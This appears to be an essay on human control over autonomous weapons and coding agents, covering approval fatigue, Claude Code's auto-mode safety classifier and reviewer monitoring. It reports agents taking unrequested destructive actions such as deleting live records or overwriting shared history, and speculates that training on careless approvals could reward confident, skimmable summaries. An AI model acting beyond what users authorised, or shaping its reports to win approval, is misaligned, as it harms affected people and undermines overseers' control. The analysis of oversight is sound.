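Campaigners who want people to stay in charge often demand "meaningful human control". The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined this phrase more precisely in 2018 with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts around it that bear on those reasons. The second, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack.

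In a hypothetical strike with a weapon like Harpy, a commander wants to destroy a mobile radar without harming civilians, and sends the weapon to search an area 10 km wide for two hours. After an hour, the radar's crew parks next to a clinic and switches the radar on. The weapon detects the signal and dives, and the explosion kills several patients.

The strike fails the tracking condition because the clinic was a strong reason for the commander not to attack, but the weapon responds only to radar signals. The same weapon could meet the condition over open sea, where there are no clinics.

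Tracing depends on what people knew. If the commander understood that the weapon ignored its surroundings and still sent it over a town, the deaths can be traced to her. If the maker falsely told her that it avoided buildings, the deaths may be traceable to the manager who approved that claim. But if each engineer understood one component and nobody understood how the whole weapon would behave, the tracing condition is not met, leaving the responsibility gap Sparrow described.

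Now suppose an operator had to approve the attack within ten seconds, using a map that showed the radar but not the clinic. The operator would be in the loop, but the attack would still fail the tracking condition. Live video and the power to abort would have helped more than an approval button. The two conditions help to identify this difference, but they don't specify how responsive a weapon must be before anyone may use it.

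### Davidovic's objection

Davidovic shares the campaigners' aims but thinks they put too much faith in a human in the loop. Her first reason is that a weapon may work better without one, especially when it must react in seconds or combine information from hundreds of drones. She thinks a person should obviously be included if that improves safety. Otherwise, it is hard to justify adding one for safety's sake, and experiments on human review in other fields suggest that adding a weaker judge can make decisions worse.

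Her second reason concerns how developers test these systems. In a US project called CODE, one person supervises a group of drones and has three apparent opportunities for control: marking out the area to search, confirming each target and accepting the plan of attack. But developers test the drones and the operator together, and if operators keep rejecting correct targets, the developers change the display or the training. Davidovic imagines operators who hesitate whenever a legitimate target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. If the developers remove the misleading detail from the screen, the operators agree with the software more often.

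That may be good engineering when the object isn't a school bus. But the operators' agreement then provides little independent evidence that the software is right, and they might also agree with the software when the object is a school bus.

Finally, Davidovic sees no moral difference between choosing one target and describing a group of targets when the information is equally good. Her example is a base's defence system that attacks anyone who approaches in enemy uniform carrying a rocket launcher. Her argument is persuasive for a system that checks the description just before it fires, but less so for a weapon that searches for hours while the situation changes. She also accepts that people should avoid some uses of AI altogether, such as killer robots that rely on facial recognition.

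Human review of targets was reportedly little more than a formality in a recent war. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The officers said the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

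The officers' account is detailed, but outsiders can't check it against the army's records. If the account is right, the review could catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake but not a man who shared a militant's name. People still ordered and carried out the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, and a ban on removing the human would not have applied to it.

Software can also check people's targeting decisions. In 2026 a strike hit an elementary school beside an Iranian naval base in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon opened an investigation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that some experts hope software could reduce targeting errors by comparing planned targets with public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review.

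### The rules at the end of 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

A conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026 gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, Khaama Press reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" because a treaty remains possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross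 called it a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto.

The Red Cross wants to ban weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. These rules would close much of the responsibility gap and address the dignity argument, while still allowing systems that shoot down missiles. However, they would bind only the countries that joined, and some major military powers oppose the current approach.

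American policy requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, and "appropriate" leaves much room for interpretation. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to NDTV, the new text describes systems in which AI starts an action while a human monitors it, and says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", but also warns against relying too heavily on AI. In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official said that a human was always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

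In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to build and supply autonomous systems, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Congress may set limits. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but the panel's approval alone does not make them law.

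The American government has also fought one of its suppliers over the issue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon insisted that it be free to use what it bought for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

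Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon could exclude the company under a second law, which the majority read as not requiring a bad motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon had argued soldiers could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and that the court found this fear reasonable. The judges said they had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

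Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still undecided two days later, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons are acceptable, and the dispute was partly about who should decide that. A supplier that knows its software makes mistakes has good reason to refuse a use in which those mistakes could kill people, and the tracing condition depends on developers who take responsibility in this way. But voters can't remove a company's chief executive, and an army can't easily plan an operation around software whose maker may forbid its use. If Congress wrote the limits into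 law, they would apply to every supplier instead of depending on one company's contract.

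## Software agents that ask their users for approval

Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, partly because it thought a human should make the final decision. Humans did make the decisions in its coding product, Claude Code, but they approved almost every request.

Claude Code is an AI agent. The term has no agreed definition, but according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, an agent usually plans and acts over several steps to reach a user's goal. It also has tools, which are connections to other software that let it search the web, change files or make payments. A chatbot that only writes text leaves the user to act on it. An agent uses the result of each action to choose the next, so it runs its own decision loop.

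IMDA separates the range of actions open to an agent from its autonomy, which is how much it decides for itself. A person may have to approve every action, only significant ones such as payments, or only critical ones such as deleting a database. Alternatively, the person may just observe. They are on the loop if they can stop the agent in time, and out of the loop if they only read the records afterwards.

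### One coding task

Suppose a clinic's website sometimes records an appointment twice, and the clinic's developer asks an agent to fix it. The table shows when the agent would need approval under the default settings of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. IMDA described CodeBuddy in the May 2026 update to its framework.

| Next action | Approval needed | Can the developer undo it? |
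|---|---|---|
| Read the booking program | No | Nothing changes |
| Edit two files | Yes, once per session | Yes, from a saved copy |
| Run the program's tests | Yes, but one approval can cover later uses | Usually |
| Look up documentation online | Yes | Nothing to undo |
| Delete duplicate bookings from the live database | Yes | Only with a backup |

The developer approves the first three requests, which are harmless. The agent then asks to run a command that keeps each patient's first booking and deletes the second. This request looks much like the others, and the developer approves it too. But some patients had made the second booking to change the time of the first, and they will arrive to find they have no appointment.

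CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language, which would help a developer who couldn't read this one. An explanation would not help much here, because nothing in the program shows why a patient booked twice. The clinic's receptionist probably knows, but the approval request goes only to the developer.

When a software agent fixing a website asks a developer to approve a deletion, the developer is both the agent's user and the person responsible for checking it. Uber paid its operator in Tempe to watch the road, but this developer wants the website fixed, and every refusal delays the developer's own work. If the deletion goes wrong, there will be a record that the developer approved it. That could make the developer a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over, although someone who approves a deletion without reading it deserves some of the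 blame.

### How checking may weaken the checker

Agents can make damaging mistakes, and in 2026 some took serious actions that nobody had authorised. The usual remedy is human oversight, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh work for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Passi works for the research institute Data & Society.

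They first argue that an agent produces plans, explanations, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, and that the user has to follow all this while also thinking about the task. Constant requests for approval lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The user also loses practice. A developer who hands over the coding spends less time looking for evidence, comparing explanations and finding mistakes, which are the skills needed to judge the agent's code. A beginner who has always used an agent may never acquire these skills. Bainbridge described the same problem in control rooms, where operators must take over from automated systems without practice.

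Finally, poor checking could make later agents harder to check. Companies often train AI models on human feedback, and judge agents partly by how often users approve of the agents' actions. Suppose a tired user approves a plan because its summary sounds confident. If the company treats that approval as a considered judgement, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody at the company intends this. The next user would have even less reason to look closely.

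### What the studies measured

The best direct evidence about attention comes from small studies of programmers. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed four engineers at a large software company in the Philippines as each used an agent called Cline to write a script that found a particular spreadsheet and copied its data into a new one. The engineers paid attention while the agent planned, but two looked around the room while it worked. Another looked at its output and made the remark that became the paper's title. Immediately afterwards, none could correctly say how many functions (self-contained blocks of code) the script had, and only two understood what the first function did.

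The engineers did check the spreadsheet, and one of them made the agent correct it. That may be a sensible way to divide one's attention when a script will be used only once. The study had no comparison group of engineers who wrote the script themselves, who might also have forgotten how many functions it had. Four people lost interest during one task, but the study doesn't show that they lost a skill.

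Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers set limits and worked on the plan with the agent before it started, watched it work, and reviewed the result. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. However, a clinic's booking software could pass its tests and still mishandle changed appointments if nobody had written a test for them. The interviews describe the developers' habits, but the researchers did not measure how many errors the developers missed or whether their judgement had become worse.

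Mitchell and colleagues base their claims about lasting effects on an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies and on early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither study was about supervising agents. Their accounts of how dull the work is come from a blog, a doctor's newsletter and an anonymous Reddit post, and people who don't mind the work have less reason to write about it.

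The effect on training is conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". They cite research in which people preferred chatbots that flattered them. This shows that approval can reward the wrong behaviour, but not that inattentive users have already made any agent worse.

### The developers' case for fewer requests

By default, Claude Code originally asked users for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so users see far fewer requests. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers and published its reasons in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

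Users had been approving 97% of individual requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Some probably just preferred another design, but a plan is also easier to judge than a single command because it shows the whole job at once.

The company's experiment is stronger evidence. It hired 1,053 testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, the company replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Auto mode had allowed only six of the commands that the testers refused, so having a tester also check everything it allowed would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

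The testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But they missed about five out of six even early on, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure. They may have been careless because the project was artificial and they had nothing to lose, and a developer might read more carefully when their own clinic's database is at risk.

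Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make it look worse than it is. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, and it benefits if people trust its agent with longer jobs.

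An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tested the software on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the software missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the software had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes does not give permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A human decision is most useful in these cases because the user knows best what they meant.

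Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Kai, an engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, makes a similar distinction. He uses auto mode for all his own coding, often running three or four sessions at once, but goes back to reviewing the work himself when it touches other teams.

### Three objections to the argument

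Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and that following a plan as it unfolds is much harder than judging a web page. This is an important difference. They also cite the self-reports and the essay study, though neither can show whether an effect will last. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up.

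Anthropic's figures suggest that people have adapted mainly by getting rid of the approval requests. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. About 62% of users had turned off the requests at some point or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

Another objection is that better tools will be enough, because clear explanations and full records will let users see what an agent is doing. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and many of their own proposals are tools. But they point out that explanations can be wrong, that people seldom study them closely, and that no screen design can give a tired worker a break. These are good replies to someone who wants to show users more information, but they are less effective against auto mode, which does the checking itself. Mitchell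 and colleagues accept automatic checks for matters that do not require judgement. Anthropic's results support roughly that division, since the software did well on clearly dangerous commands and worse at determining what a user had agreed to.

Some people expect agents to need less oversight as companies get better at alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this will happen, that regulations require oversight now, and that agents will never be perfect because different users want conflicting things. But an agent doesn't have to be perfect to need less checking. Both the arithmetic of review and the experiments on combining people with AI suggest that a person may make a good system's results worse.

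A well-intentioned developer can still lack facts that an agent needs to act correctly. A clinic's agent, for example, could do exactly what its developer wanted and still delete the wrong bookings, because the developer didn't know that some patients had changed their appointments.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh, Alexandra Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli oppose systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They review agent products and research, and conclude that the risks to people grow as users give up control. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, which leave some control with a human, but say the risks of these agents also depend on the task and on what the human does.

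The argument about limits is persuasive, because if an agent can give itself new abilities, nobody can list in advance the harms it might cause or decide which actions need a person's approval. Claude Code in auto mode writes and runs code but has limits on what it may do, so it is not clearly the kind of system the paper opposes.

The claim that giving up control always adds risk is harder to accept. In Anthropic's experiment, having software approve commands instead of people would have prevented more dangerous ones. The later paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also weakens the case for semi-autonomous agents, because a user who approves everything provides little control. IMDA usefully distinguishes an agent's actions from its autonomy. An agent that can only read files is fairly safe without approvals, while one that can delete a database may be dangerous even if a bored user has to approve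 each command.

### What the remedies cost

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to support people who oversee agents, and recommend using several together. The table compares the main ones.

| Remedy | Intended benefit | Main cost | Who is likely to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only for irreversible or high-stakes actions | More attention for each request | Smaller mistakes may go unnoticed | People affected by those mistakes |
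| Recording one's own view first | Less influence from the agent's answer | Time spent on each decision | Users |
| Planted errors | A measure of what reviewers catch | Surveillance and interruptions | Workers |
| Rotation | Fresh attention | More qualified staff and repeated handovers | Employers and colleagues |
| Practice without the agent | Skills stay in use | Slower work | Employers, or workers in their own time |

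The January 2026 framework from Singapore's IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. It also recommends approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as usual. At the clinic, following these recommendations would reduce four requests to one. But a reversible change can have irreversible effects. The developer can restore an old version of the booking program in seconds, but that doesn't undo a treatment that a patient missed because of the new version.

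Having fewer requests also makes other remedies practical. Spending 30 seconds writing down a view before each of 100 requests would take a developer 50 minutes a day, while doing so for three important requests would take a minute and a half. The clinic's developer might write down which bookings to delete before seeing the agent's command, and in doing so wonder why some patients had booked twice. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that make them think in this way, so a company competing for customers has a reason to leave the step out.

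Employers can directly measure how well reviewers check by planting errors and counting how many they catch, a method already used in airport baggage screening. Estimating one person's catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 planted errors, or two a week for about a year. A team of 50 would see that many in one week if each person saw two. Measuring the team's overall catch rate would therefore be faster, and the employer would not need to keep a record of each worker.

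Some monitoring focuses on individuals. In the May 2026 version of its guidance, IMDA suggests tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, and using data analysis to find "outlier" humans whose decisions differ from the norm. If almost everyone approves almost everything, the outlier may be the only person reading the requests. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. They also warn that a measure can stop working once people try to score well on it. For example, a worker who knows that quick approvals look bad can wait before clicking. A union agreement like the one at Kongsberg could limit who sees the data and how they use it.

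Rotating reviewers can relieve boredom, but the testers did poorly even at the start of their sessions, which suggests that a fresh reviewer may still miss most dangerous commands. The replacement also has to learn what the agent has been doing. Practice without the agent addresses the loss of skill more directly than rotation does. IMDA warns that agents are taking over the entry-level tasks on which new staff used to learn, and that a company may then be unable to do the work when its agents fail. Each company may still prefer to hire people whose training other companies paid for, as employers could when apprenticeships for machinists declined.

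How well approval works depends heavily on whether employers count checking as work. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The most productive developers may have adopted it first, so auto mode may not have caused the whole increase. But if colleagues review 25% more changes in the same hours, each change gets 20% less of their time. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to drop output targets that discourage scrutiny, and to have an agent's work checked by someone who does not benefit from approving it. A clinic with several developers could ask a second one to approve the deletion.

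People who use agents alone have no colleague to ask and no employer to pay for the extra time that reviewing takes. IMDA notes that people who create software by describing what they want may lack the expertise to review the code. Their protection depends largely on the settings chosen by the company that provides the agent. In October 2026, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps for individual and team subscribers. A shop owner who can't read a database command gains little from being asked to approve it, and would be safer if the agent had no permission to delete customer records.
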